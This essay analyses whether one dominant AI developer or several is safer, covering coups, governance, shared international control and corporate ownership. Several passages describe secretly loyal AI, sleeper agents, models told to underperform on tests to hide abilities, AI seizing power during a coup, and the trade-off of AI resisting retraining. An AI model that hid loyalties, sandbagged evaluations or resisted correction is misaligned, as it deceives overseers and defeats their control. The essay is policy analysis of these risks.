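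An open letter of August 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies supports both halves of this forecast. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the signatories warned that organizations had only months to prepare, because AI was making advanced hacking cheaper. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes a more encouraging passage, which says that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up over years.

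Barak is less sure about biological weapons. An attacker still has to obtain materials and avoid detection while producing and spreading a pathogen, but for many people the main obstacle may be a lack of knowledge, which AI can supply. A new vaccine also takes much longer to reach millions of people than a software repair, which can reach millions of computers overnight. Barak therefore accepts that models should refuse some requests, but expects freely available models to provide the same information eventually. He would use the time gained to detect outbreaks earlier, produce vaccines faster and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also wants any restrictions to be narrow and to address measurable risks.

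The two sides differ partly over how much gatekeeping weakens defense. Suppose that wide access to AI leads to one attempted catastrophe a year, and that well-equipped defenders stop 99% of attempts, so a catastrophe happens about once a century. If a gatekeeper reduces attempts to one every ten years, but its refusals leave defenders so poorly equipped that they stop only 80% of them, a catastrophe happens about once every fifty years. The gatekeeper makes the world safer only if defenders can still stop more than 90% of attempts.

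A single leader could avoid much of this trade-off by refusing attackers while giving hospitals, software companies and vaccine researchers early access. Barak adds that defenders could win many kinds of contest if they had far more computing power than attackers, and a single leader would probably have plenty to lend them. But the leader would choose whom to help, and a selfish one might protect its own hospitals and those of countries that pay, while leaving a poor country without the AI it needs to defend itself.

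## Abuse of power by the leader

A leader powerful enough to choose which hospitals to protect from hackers can also shut down newspapers. Hopeful versions of the case for a single leader assume that the leader will use this power well. Whether that is true depends on who leads, because a tyrant with the same AI and the same lead would abuse the power.

A lead that gives a developer time to spare also makes abuse harder to stop. If the developer hid spyware in government computers, nobody else would have an AI good enough to find it, and customers who objected would have no equally good system to switch to. Close rivals would have hurried the leader, but they could also have resisted it, exposed it or taken its place.

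Other checks on the leader may remain. A company that leads in AI is still subject to a government, and a government project may still have to answer to courts and voters. But these institutions would have to supervise a leader whose AI is far better than their own.

### One western project or several

Forethought examined this problem when it compared having one Western AGI project with having several. To create a single project, the US government would have to merge the existing ones or close all but the leader. Either step would concentrate power in three ways.

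With no competitors, the project would have more chips and researchers than any of the companies it replaced. Few people outside it would understand its systems well enough to expose wrongdoing, and none would have a rival's commercial reason to try. The project would also be under less pressure to show that its AI serves users rather than the project.

With a single leader, everyone else would have worse access to AI, because the leader wouldn't face the competition that forces companies to sell good systems soon and at low prices. One reader objected that a monopoly would want to sell too, since it could charge far more than its costs. Forethought replied that a monopoly could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the strongest for itself. Another reader thought people could wait a few more years for the benefits. Forethought was more worried about what might happen in those years,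 because it thinks even a short period of very unequal power makes totalitarianism more likely.

A single project would also have closer ties to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The project would gain state resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. Governments already have a strong interest in what AI companies allow. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over legal limits on the use of Claude. It also describes the military's use of Claude for targeting in the Iran war. A single project's refusal would matter more than that of one company among several, but this would give the government a stronger reason to take the project over. If it did, no independent developer would be left to refuse.

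Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power in this way. A single project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and it could accept limits on its own authority, but it could later reverse both policies. A company with competitors, by contrast, has to keep its customers to survive. Forethought had seen no plan nearly robust enough to stop a project from ignoring such limits once it was very powerful.

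It also lists several ways it could be wrong. Only a single project might be secure enough against theft, or regulation might fail to reduce racing among western companies. China might not speed up as much as the United States did, and somebody might design a project with limits that hold. Merging could even spread power more widely, if bureaucracy slowed the United States so much that China kept up. Forethought gives that last possibility little weight. It thinks that how well either arrangement is designed matters much more than which one a country chooses.

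### Readers who worry more about AI takeover

Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. One reader replied that Forethought's whole argument depends on this estimate, because people can abuse AI only while they control it. If they will probably lose control, the number of projects matters less than the quality of the one that succeeds first. The reader did not want defense officials or a company to decide humanity's future, but would prefer control by almost any human group to an accidental loss of control.

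Another reader wanted as few attempts at AGI as possible. The reader argued that if attackers have an advantage over defenders, a single misaligned system could be fatal, and an aligned system built earlier would help little. Forethought answered that one good project might also save everyone. A responsible company could find and share an alignment method, or it could push the others to be more careful by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors.

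In a later exchange, the same reader pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and people used them anyway because they were so capable. Forethought's side agreed and had become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

That preference makes sense if a second project greatly reduces the risk of power abuse while a sixth mostly adds another chance of misalignment. Suppose that, if people keep control of AI, the chance of successful power abuse is 12% with one project, 4% with two and 1% with six. Suppose also that each project has an independent risk of a fatal misalignment mistake, either 2% or 15%.

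| Number of projects | Total risk if each has a 2% misalignment risk | Total risk if each has a 15% misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14% | 25% |
| Two | 8% | 31% |
| Six | 12% | 63% |

Two projects are safest at the lower misalignment risk, and a single project is safest at the higher one. The figures are illustrative and treat a human dictatorship and an AI takeover as equally bad. The first reader would consider the dictatorship better, while Forethought is unsure and thinks that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

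Changing who leads can reverse either result. A single leader that would never abuse its power lowers the total risk with one project to 2% or 15%, the lowest figure in each column. A leader with a 60% chance of successfully abusing its power raises the total to 61% or 66%, the highest in each. So even someone who worries mostly about misalignment has reason to ask who would lead.

### Why rulers have needed other people

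A ruler who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to guard the streets, officials to sign the orders and workers to keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) mentions the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out the order. A third official obeyed and dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals showed the public that something was badly wrong.

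If a coup needs the help of 50 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, the chance that all 50 cooperate is only about 8%. If 50 copies of one AI model replaced the officers, they would probably all make the same choice, so a 5% chance of refusal would leave the plotter with a 95% chance of full cooperation. The plotter could also test the order on a private copy first, which is much safer than sounding out an officer who might report the conversation.

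Obedient AI removes even that 5%. If AI can run the power stations, a general strike puts much less pressure on a ruler. After a coup, the new ruler could replace the people who had helped and would not have to keep any promises to them. Olson's autocrat left his subjects part of their income because he needed them to keep working, and a ruler with an AI workforce would have less reason to do that.

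A plotter would not have to automate the whole army. According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

### Three ways AI could help a leader seize power

Forethought's report on coups considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. It lists three things that would make a coup easier: AI that is loyal to a leader instead of to institutions, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

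AI may end up loyal to a leader even if nobody is planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers as tensions rise. Their developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance for when the two conflict, so they carry out some illegal orders. If the army had several suppliers, some robots might refuse an order that others accepted. With only one supplier, a single mistake in how the robots are trained to obey, or a single successful demand from the head of state, affects every system the state uses. However, a country with a long lead over its enemies has less need to send robots into service before testing them properly.

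A secret loyalty is an AI's hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Forethought describes how a chief executive might replace employees with obedient AI and then order it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal. That generation would design later ones with the same loyalty, until some of them were running military systems. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

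A single leader makes a secret loyalty in its AI models much harder to detect. Nobody outside the project would have the expertise to audit the models, and any AI the project used as an auditor might share the loyalty. If several developers had similar abilities, their systems could monitor one another in places such as the armed forces. But Forethought concedes that a chief executive in a fierce race can more easily justify skipping the internal checks that would reveal a secret loyalty.

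Exclusive access means that only a few people can use AI far more powerful than anyone else has. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still had not released it when Forethought's report came out in April 2025. Such delays could matter much more once AI does all of the research. Forethought cites a forthcoming estimate of a 40% chance that the first four months after that would bring as much progress as three recent years. In that case, a four-month delay would leave the public as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT.

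Access could become unequal inside the project as well. A chief executive might demand unmonitored use of the best model to work faster, and a head of state might demand it for national security. Either could hide a secretly loyal model's abilities by telling it to do badly on tests. A single leader has no competitor pushing it to release its best systems, and no other developer's staff have anything similar.

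Gatekeeping can make a coup easier because people inside the project who can still use the withheld AI gain a great advantage over the rest of the country. Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is highest when only one actor has access to such abilities, and would rather several trusted bodies shared it.

A coup could also end with the AI in charge. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Forethought's report, points out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and cannot easily have other people control it during the coup. If the AI is secretly misaligned, it may take power for itself. People who worry mainly about AI takeover therefore also have a reason to worry about an ambitious leader.

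### When there are several developers

Several developers could also abuse their power, separately or together. Forethought considers the danger serious even if several companies have similar AI, and with more companies, more people might attempt such abuse.

Suppose that each developer has an independent 5% chance of trying to seize power. If a single leader's attempt would succeed half the time, the risk of a successful seizure is 2.5%. With five developers, the others might resist so well that an attempt succeeds only 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1.2%. Five developers are safer than one only if rivals lower the success rate from 50% to below about 10%.

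The five might also collude. In this example, an extra 1.3% chance of a successful joint plot would cancel the advantage. They could harm people even without planning a coup together. If all five depended on the same government for contracts, they might all agree to cut off the same journalists.

Rivals can also be less independent than they look. Forethought suggests that a leading developer with very strong hacking abilities might sabotage other companies' training or make their models secretly loyal to itself. Several developers therefore protect people best when they are about equally strong, have different interests and can inspect one another's systems. Five ruthless companies that cooperate may well be worse than one trustworthy leader. But when real rivals exist, people's safety depends less on the character of any one developer.

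### Why a dominant project's institutions matter so much

If one of six similar companies has a weak board and a reckless chief executive, employees and customers can leave for a competitor, and the other five can build defenses against what it does. A dominant project with the same board and chief executive would face much less of this pressure. Its internal rules about who can give orders to the AI, who sees the records and who can dismiss the chief executive would then affect everyone.

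Dominance may also change the people in charge. People behave well partly because they need the goodwill of others, and someone who no longer needs it may gradually stop caring about it. A project expected to bring enormous power will attract people who want that power. Good institutions have to keep such people out, and also restrain those who were decent when they arrived, because power may change them.

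Even if the leader stays kind, everyone else depends on that kindness continuing. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination. In their view, a slave with a gentle master is not free, because the master could become cruel at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. A single leader that nobody can restrain would put other people in a similar position.

### The four parts of trustworthiness

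A leader is trustworthy if it has good aims, competence, constraint, and evidence that outsiders can check. Good aims means the leader does not want to use its position against others. Competence means it can do what it intends, which includes keeping control of its AI and its staff. Constraint means somebody else can stop the leader if its aims are bad or become bad. The evidence must let people outside the project verify the other three without taking the leader's word for them.

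Any one of these can exist without the other three. A founder may sincerely want to cure diseases but run a careless, secretive project in which no one can overrule him, and a dishonest deputy could use the AI to take over. A secret police force may be highly competent and have an AI that does exactly what its director wants, which is to crush the opposition.

Constraint can exist without good intentions, competence or public evidence. A court might have secret authority to switch off an AI project run by a power-hungry and incompetent minister. The court may be able to stop the minister, but citizens who have never heard of this authority cannot rely on it. Evidence can also exist without the other qualities. A dictator might let foreign inspectors see everything, and they might confirm that his project is badly run, that nobody can overrule him and that he plans to invade his neighbor.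 Openness helps people trust a leader only if what they find is reassuring.

Three of the four are not enough. A leader that is well-meaning, competent and properly constrained may be harmless, but if it lets nobody check, its rivals will not know that. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a runner-up that fears the leader takes more risks to beat it, so the leader's secrecy could make the race more dangerous even though the fear is mistaken.

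Anthropic has published unusually detailed aims, so it is a useful example of how much protection good aims offer. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behavior it wants its models to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes that the constitution compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution says Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". An AI that really did this would not be obedient AI, and it would preserve some of the check that soldiers' ability to refuse orders has placed on rulers.

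But Anthropic also warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to these ideals. Publishing an aim does not show that the company can achieve it, so outsiders still need to test how the models behave. The constraint itself could also change. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the constitution does not specify who is in charge of changing it or who must approve a change. He thinks it is much too early to make changes difficult, since the company is still learning what the document should contain. That is a sensible reason for flexibility, but flexibility means that the people who wrote the rule against helping Anthropic seize power might also be able to remove it.

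An essay in Lawfare warns against treating Claude as though it were simply a good person, because the company that builds, configures and sells it holds the real power. A user may have many pleasant, honest conversations with a model and still learn very little about who could retrain it.

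## Whether rules and AI design can replace a trustworthy leader

If safeguards could reliably stop a leader from abusing its AI, more of the case for a single leader would hold no matter who led. The three proposed safeguards are limits on what the project may do, a requirement that several parties agree before it acts, and AI that refuses to help anyone seize power. A leader who willingly accepts these safeguards may not need them, so they should be judged by whether they would survive a leader who wanted to remove them.

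### Separating training from sales

Developers build a large AI model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns general abilities from an enormous amount of data. In post-training, developers adjust it for particular uses, such as answering questions or writing software. In the online discussion about merging western AI projects, one participant proposed giving pre-training to a single "Pre-Training Project" and leaving most post-training to private companies.

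The project would train the models, test them for catastrophic risks, and do only the post-training it needed for that work. More than five companies would then adapt the models, turn them into products and sell access. Only the project could increase the computing power used for pre-training, so western developers would not race each other to train bigger models, though they might still race China. Since the project could not sell products, it could not charge monopoly prices or spend huge profits on lobbying.

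The companies would have a strong commercial interest in keeping this arrangement. If the project began to hold back its best models, they would probably notice and complain sooner than a government inspector would. But they could not replace the project, because the rules would forbid them to train a comparable model. The proposal also lets the project build AI agents for its own research, and a dishonest leader could use them to develop much stronger systems without ever sharing them. The proposal's author admits that more work is needed to see whether anyone could really limit the project's power.

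Forethought suggests requiring a leading developer to sell either cheap online access to models nearly as good as its best, or the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Effective computing power also counts improvements in software. A hostile leader could cut off online access in minutes, but it could not recall weights that other developers already had. If it stopped sharing, they would fall behind but could keep building on the last model they received.

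Sharing weights also shortens the lead. If effective computing power grows tenfold each year, other developers are never more than about a year behind. If faster AI research raises that growth to tenfold each month, they are never more than about a month behind. The leader then has less power to abuse, but also less spare time to work on safety, and thieves have more places to steal the weights from. The rule therefore protects people from a bad leader partly by giving up the benefits of having a single leader.

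Forethought would also consider restricting a central project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. These restrictions help protect the other limits on the project, since a project that cannot pay for political influence will find it harder to get those limits repealed. The restrictions work best against spending, which leaves records. If the leader had its AI write private messages to persuade legislators one at a time, an auditor would have much less to find.

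### Evaluators inside the company

Someone outside the project has to check whether it obeys its limits. The most ambitious current plan for this in the United States is the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence). Two Democrats and one Republican in the House published an outline in November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2.

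The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The two competing bills would leave the testing to independent organizations. Testing before internal use matters a great deal for preventing power abuse, because a leader could use an unreleased model to plan a coup.

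The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to set limits on how fast their models improve and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that companies would face civil penalties for violations and that the government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

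How well this would work depends on who leads. If the leader is a company, it cannot dismiss the evaluators, who answer to a government with courts and police. If the leader is a project run by the president, the evaluators and the project answer to the same person. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary, who would decide whether to block a model. The draft lets states pass stronger laws, which would help against a company if federal enforcement became lax, but states have little authority over a federal project.

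The draft also seems better suited to accidents than to abuse. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A leader who orders an AI to spy on journalists intends the result, so other laws would have to cover that.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a safeguard for a government project. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject important decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. A president could not lawfully abolish the board alone. But if the project ignored the board, its members would need someone else to cut off the project's money or electricity.

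### Several governments in one project

Shared control is meant to solve this problem by giving other governments power over the project itself. The philosopher William MacAskill describes how it might work in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project.

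The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, deciding when to deploy a model, and limiting what the AI's constitution can contain. Those limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Everyday instructions to the AI are not on the list of major decisions, although a series of such instructions could also help someone gain power.

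The United States could reach the two-thirds voting threshold alone if shares sold to companies don't count as votes. It has 52% of the votes, and all nine founders, including the United States, have 67%, just over two thirds. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but could not vote with them. If they bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or about 68%. The only remaining limit would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree.

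MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for its data centers. The project would encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, so that no one could use them until enough founders combined their pieces. This would make it hard for one country to take the model for itself. It would help less against a country already running the model in its own data centers, because the weights have to be combined for the model to run.

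Kill switches are the strongest of these safeguards because a founder could use one without winning a vote. But any of the nine governments could also use one by mistake. If each had an independent 2% chance each year of shutting the project down without good reason, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be about 17% a year. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept shared kill switches, and mentions an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

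The case for shared control is that a plot would need many accomplices. If each of the nine governments had an independent 10% chance of supporting an abuse of power, the chance that at least six would support it is less than 0.01%. Real allies are much less independent, since several rely on American protection and might give in to the same threat. Forethought favors democracies as members partly because of a survey about rule by a strong leader or the military. In the countries most likely to join, 31% of people approved of such rule, which is still a large minority, compared with 64% across all 24 countries surveyed.

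MacAskill worries that his own proposal would concentrate power, and that such an unusual institution might make decisions badly and slowly. He has grown more hesitant since he first wrote it, because he now thinks it more likely that AI-driven progress in software will be fairly modest and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, both of which would make a monopoly less necessary. He also expects many of the details to be wrong, and says he does not currently plan to pursue this line of research.

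### AI that refuses to help

The AI itself could also refuse to help anyone seize power. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse even when the request comes from Anthropic. The company lists an illegitimate seizure of power by people using AI among the most catastrophic outcomes, and mentions itself and its employees as people who might attempt one. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* observes that the constitution encourages such refusals as well as permitting them.

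But the constitution treats refusing an order differently from resisting correction. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to put safety before even ethics, where safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. Anthropic says this does not mean "blind obedience, including towards Anthropic". Claude can refuse to take part in a coup, but it should not sabotage properly authorized people's efforts to stop or correct Claude. A usurper might not count as properly authorized, but anyone with the weights and enough skill can retrain Claude with or without authorization.

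An AI that resisted all retraining would be harder for a tyrant to use, but an honest developer could not repair it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI has seriously harmful aims which retraining would fix, and a 4% chance that the leader would retrain it to help with a coup. If the two outcomes are equally bad, allowing retraining is safer. If the leader were less trustworthy and the 4% chance were 40% instead, preventing retraining would be safer. The best design therefore depends on how far people can trust the leader, even though the design was supposed to make that trust unimportant.

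A leader may be able to switch to another model instead of retraining the one that refused. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and says that some of its specialized models do not fully fit it. A leader could also divide a plot into harmless-looking tasks, or give the AI false evidence that an emergency makes the orders lawful. An AI inside the project may know only what the leader lets it see, while a human officer can go outside and check.

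OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including human agency and harm minimization. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Human agency and harm minimization are good reasons for a model to refuse to help with a coup. But since OpenAI sets the boundaries, it would also decide how they apply to OpenAI.

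The same objection applies to Anthropic. *The Enlightened Absolutists* praises Claude's constitution but argues that it isn't a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it. Lawfare objects that the name borrows the authority of public law for a corporate product. A national constitution can restrain a president because judges, legislators and soldiers may refuse to go along with a violation, but no outside body has the power to enforce Claude's constitution.

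Rulers are also likely to demand AI without such limits, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the use of Claude suggests. Even without a dispute, the project's governing board would probably keep the final say over the AI's constitution. Forethought warns that in a company, the chief executive might then deceive the board, win it over or ignore it.

Some rulers would want a limit that binds everyone but them. A president who fears his generals would welcome an AI that refused to join a coup, as long as it made an exception for him. A leader who expects to leave office soon might accept a limit with no exceptions, since it would protect him from his successor. Most rulers would therefore probably keep some of the AI's refusals but remove the ones that protect other people from them.

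An AI that refused to help seize power might also refuse to help a good leader stop others from building dangerous AI, if that meant sabotaging a foreign project or disarming another country. A less scrupulous rival with an obedient AI could still go ahead. The leader would then have to persuade other countries through negotiation, which is safer for them but may be too slow for the leader to keep its lead.

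### Who enforces the limits

Close rivals enforce some limits on a company just by competing for its customers. If there is only one project, somebody has to discover that it broke a rule, decide to act, and have enough power to make it stop.

That last condition becomes harder to meet as the project's AI improves. Suppose the leader would lose 100 if penalized for ignoring the rules. At first, it would gain 20 by ignoring them, and there is a 50% chance that the government could impose the penalty. The expected penalty is 50, so the leader complies. Later, better AI raises the gain to 60 and helps the leader hide evidence and resist pressure, which cuts the chance of a penalty to 30%. The expected penalty is now 30, less than the gain, so the leader ignores the same rules.

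While enforcement works, people don't need a trustworthy leader to be protected from abuse of power. An ambitious leader will obey out of self-interest if it would lose more than it gained by disobeying. But this lasts only as long as the enforcer can still defeat the leader, and after that people again depend on the leader's character.

Competition also has limits. Customers punish a developer for products that don't work, but they may not notice or care if the same developer helps a government spy on people abroad. The pressure from rivals also disappears once one developer pulls far enough ahead. Still, a leader has to outrun or suppress several capable organizations to escape competition, whereas the leader of a sole project might escape oversight by replacing the head of one agency.

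### Before the lead or after it

Developers can agree on limits on the leader more easily while nobody knows who will lead. Suppose that a limit would reduce the eventual leader's benefits by 30 and protect each of the other developers from a loss of 10. With five equally matched developers, each has a 20% chance of leading and an 80% chance of needing the protection. The limit's expected value to each is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2, so all five support it. A developer whose chance of leading rises above 25% would rather have no limit. After winning, the leader would gain 30 by removing the limit.

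Setting limits early also gives other governments time to build the means of enforcing them. Before a project becomes dominant, they can install kill switches, receive copies of weights and train evaluators. They can also refuse to supply chips or chip-making machines if the project will not cooperate. A promise to share power afterwards would give them none of these means, and they would have to rely on the leader to keep that promise once it no longer needed them.

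The SAFE AI Act draft might therefore take effect too late. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the draft's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs would complete the takeoff in 18 months. If such a takeoff began on the day Congress passed the law, most of the law's protections would start just as the takeoff ended. The White House has moved faster on a narrower point. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

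Acting early also has a drawback, since people know less about what they are trying to control. A strict limit on today's training methods might be useless against tomorrow's, and a badly chosen rule could be very hard to change. One answer is to allow revisions but settle early who must agree to them, so that the rules can be changed in response to new evidence, but not by the leader alone.

MacAskill's draft treaty does this only in part. Amendments need a two-thirds majority, but the arrangement is temporary, and members must agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. He and Forethought want to avoid locking in early mistakes, and they expect people to design better institutions once advanced AI can help. But members might then be negotiating when the country running the project is strongest. For example, the Netherlands has leverage today because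 the project would need its chip-making machines. If the project's AI could build these machines by then, the Netherlands would have much less leverage.

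## How control of a leading AI project changes over time

Both countries and people inside a company can lose influence over an AI project while their formal powers stay the same. The Netherlands, for example, could keep all its votes in an international project and still lose influence over it. Similarly, a company's charter may list the same owners for ten years while the people who decide what it builds change several times. Anyone who supports a single leader because they trust the people in charge therefore has to ask how long those people will stay and who might replace them.

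### Owning a project and controlling it

Formal ownership means legal rights, such as shares, votes and board seats. Effective control is the practical ability to decide what a project builds and how people use it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company before it went public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has a 26% stake in OpenAI's business but can appoint and remove every director, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

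Several people may also share effective control. A government might be able to switch a model off but not direct what it does. An engineer with the right passwords might be able to retrain the model without any authority over the company. A chief executive can usually have the model switched off or retrained, but only while the staff carry out orders.

The legal right to fire an AI project's leader may not be enough to control the project. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and four days later Altman was back. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the firing.

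OpenAI's directors had the authority to fire Altman, but a developer that loses its researchers has little left except its existing models and computers. Staff can therefore overrule a board by refusing to work for it. They could use the same power against a chief executive who tried to abuse the company's AI. As AI takes over more of the research, staff will lose some of this power, and who has the legal right to give the AI orders will matter more.

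In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms the OpenAI Foundation's power over the directors. It also lets the foundation's safety committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But under OpenAI's internal rules, the chief executive or someone standing in for him normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

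Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals did. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and she suspects that the possible profits will influence them. OpenAI has kept the chair of the safety committee off the commercial board, which should help. The committee now has a clear right to stop a release, but nobody knows whether employees and investors would accept a decision that cost them a lot of money.

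### Investors, suppliers and mergers

Investors can influence a company without voting. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Contracts with Anthropic's suppliers, several of which also own its stock, determine when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent.

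Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes some of these contracts. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the chips it leases to Anthropic. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate is 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach of the agreement. On $10 billion of notes, the difference is $400 million a year. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic removed from the public version. If delaying a model for safety testing meant missing a target, Anthropic might lose money it was counting on, and outsiders would not know how much pressure it was under to avoid the delay.

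Anthropic has enough cash to resist pressure from its suppliers for a while. It expects to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale, which alone would cover the roughly $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 30. But its commitments over a longer period come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it may need its suppliers' goodwill later. Zinner adds that the contracts do not show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure the company.

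A merger can change an AI project's owner and leave the same person in control. In February 2026, SpaceX absorbed xAI, which develops the Grok models. Elon Musk ran both companies, so the merger probably did little to change who makes the main decisions about Grok. It could still change the leader's interests, since a company that also launches rockets has more to lose in a dispute with the governments that buy launches.

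A merger can also create a single leader quickly. Suppose the leading developer is two months ahead of the second, which is ten months ahead of the third. If the first two merge, the new company is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival. People who trusted the first developer would then have to find out whether its managers or its former rival's managers were running the new company.

### What governments have done

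A government can stop a company from offering an AI model without owning any of the company. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export-control order, and Anthropic then disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers. American customers lost access too, even though export controls normally restrict what people abroad may receive.

The shutdown of Fable was temporary. Customers evidently had access to it again by the third quarter, because Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth that quarter partly to problems with the way Fable retains their data. The episode left Anthropic's owners in place, but for a time the government had more control over the models than any shareholder did. A complete shutdown would be extremely expensive, since Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week.

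An official who can stop a company's sales can also bargain with it. For example, the official might offer to lift an order if the company weakens its limits on surveillance. The official then has some power to direct the company's model, even though the company still writes the model's rules. A government may not even need to issue an order, as the National Security Agency's request to pause cryptography research suggests.

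In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon began a dispute over how the armed forces could use Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the company's limits on military use by sanctioning it under two supply-chain laws, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California ruled on August 27 that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation. Because Hegseth used two laws, a ruling on one designation may not have lifted every restriction.

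The court's ruling protected Anthropic, but it came about six months after the dispute began, which is a third of the 18-month takeoff in Gan's main scenario. A company that had to wait that long might give in first, or a less stubborn chief executive might replace the one who refused. Courts can also do little if a government legally takes over a project, because the new managers would have no reason to sue.

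### Anthropic's structure

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, describes a plan that gives the founders and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust different kinds of power. Earlier that year, PitchBook (2026), which does research for investors, had still listed as open questions whether the founders would have control and whether the Trust would keep its status.

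| Who | Formal power | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors | After fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, through another special share | Elects and removes the other four directors | No expiry date |
| Employees other than the founders | A vote on certain limited matters | For any employee who joins a rival |
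| Holders of ordinary shares | 49.9% of the general vote | No expiry date |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | No general vote | Their shares gain votes if they sell them to an unaffiliated buyer |

The founders' 50.1% majority applies only to matters that go to shareholders generally, and it does not let them elect the whole board. It is also separate from their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together, these shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but neither doing so nor issuing more shares to the public would reduce their majority.

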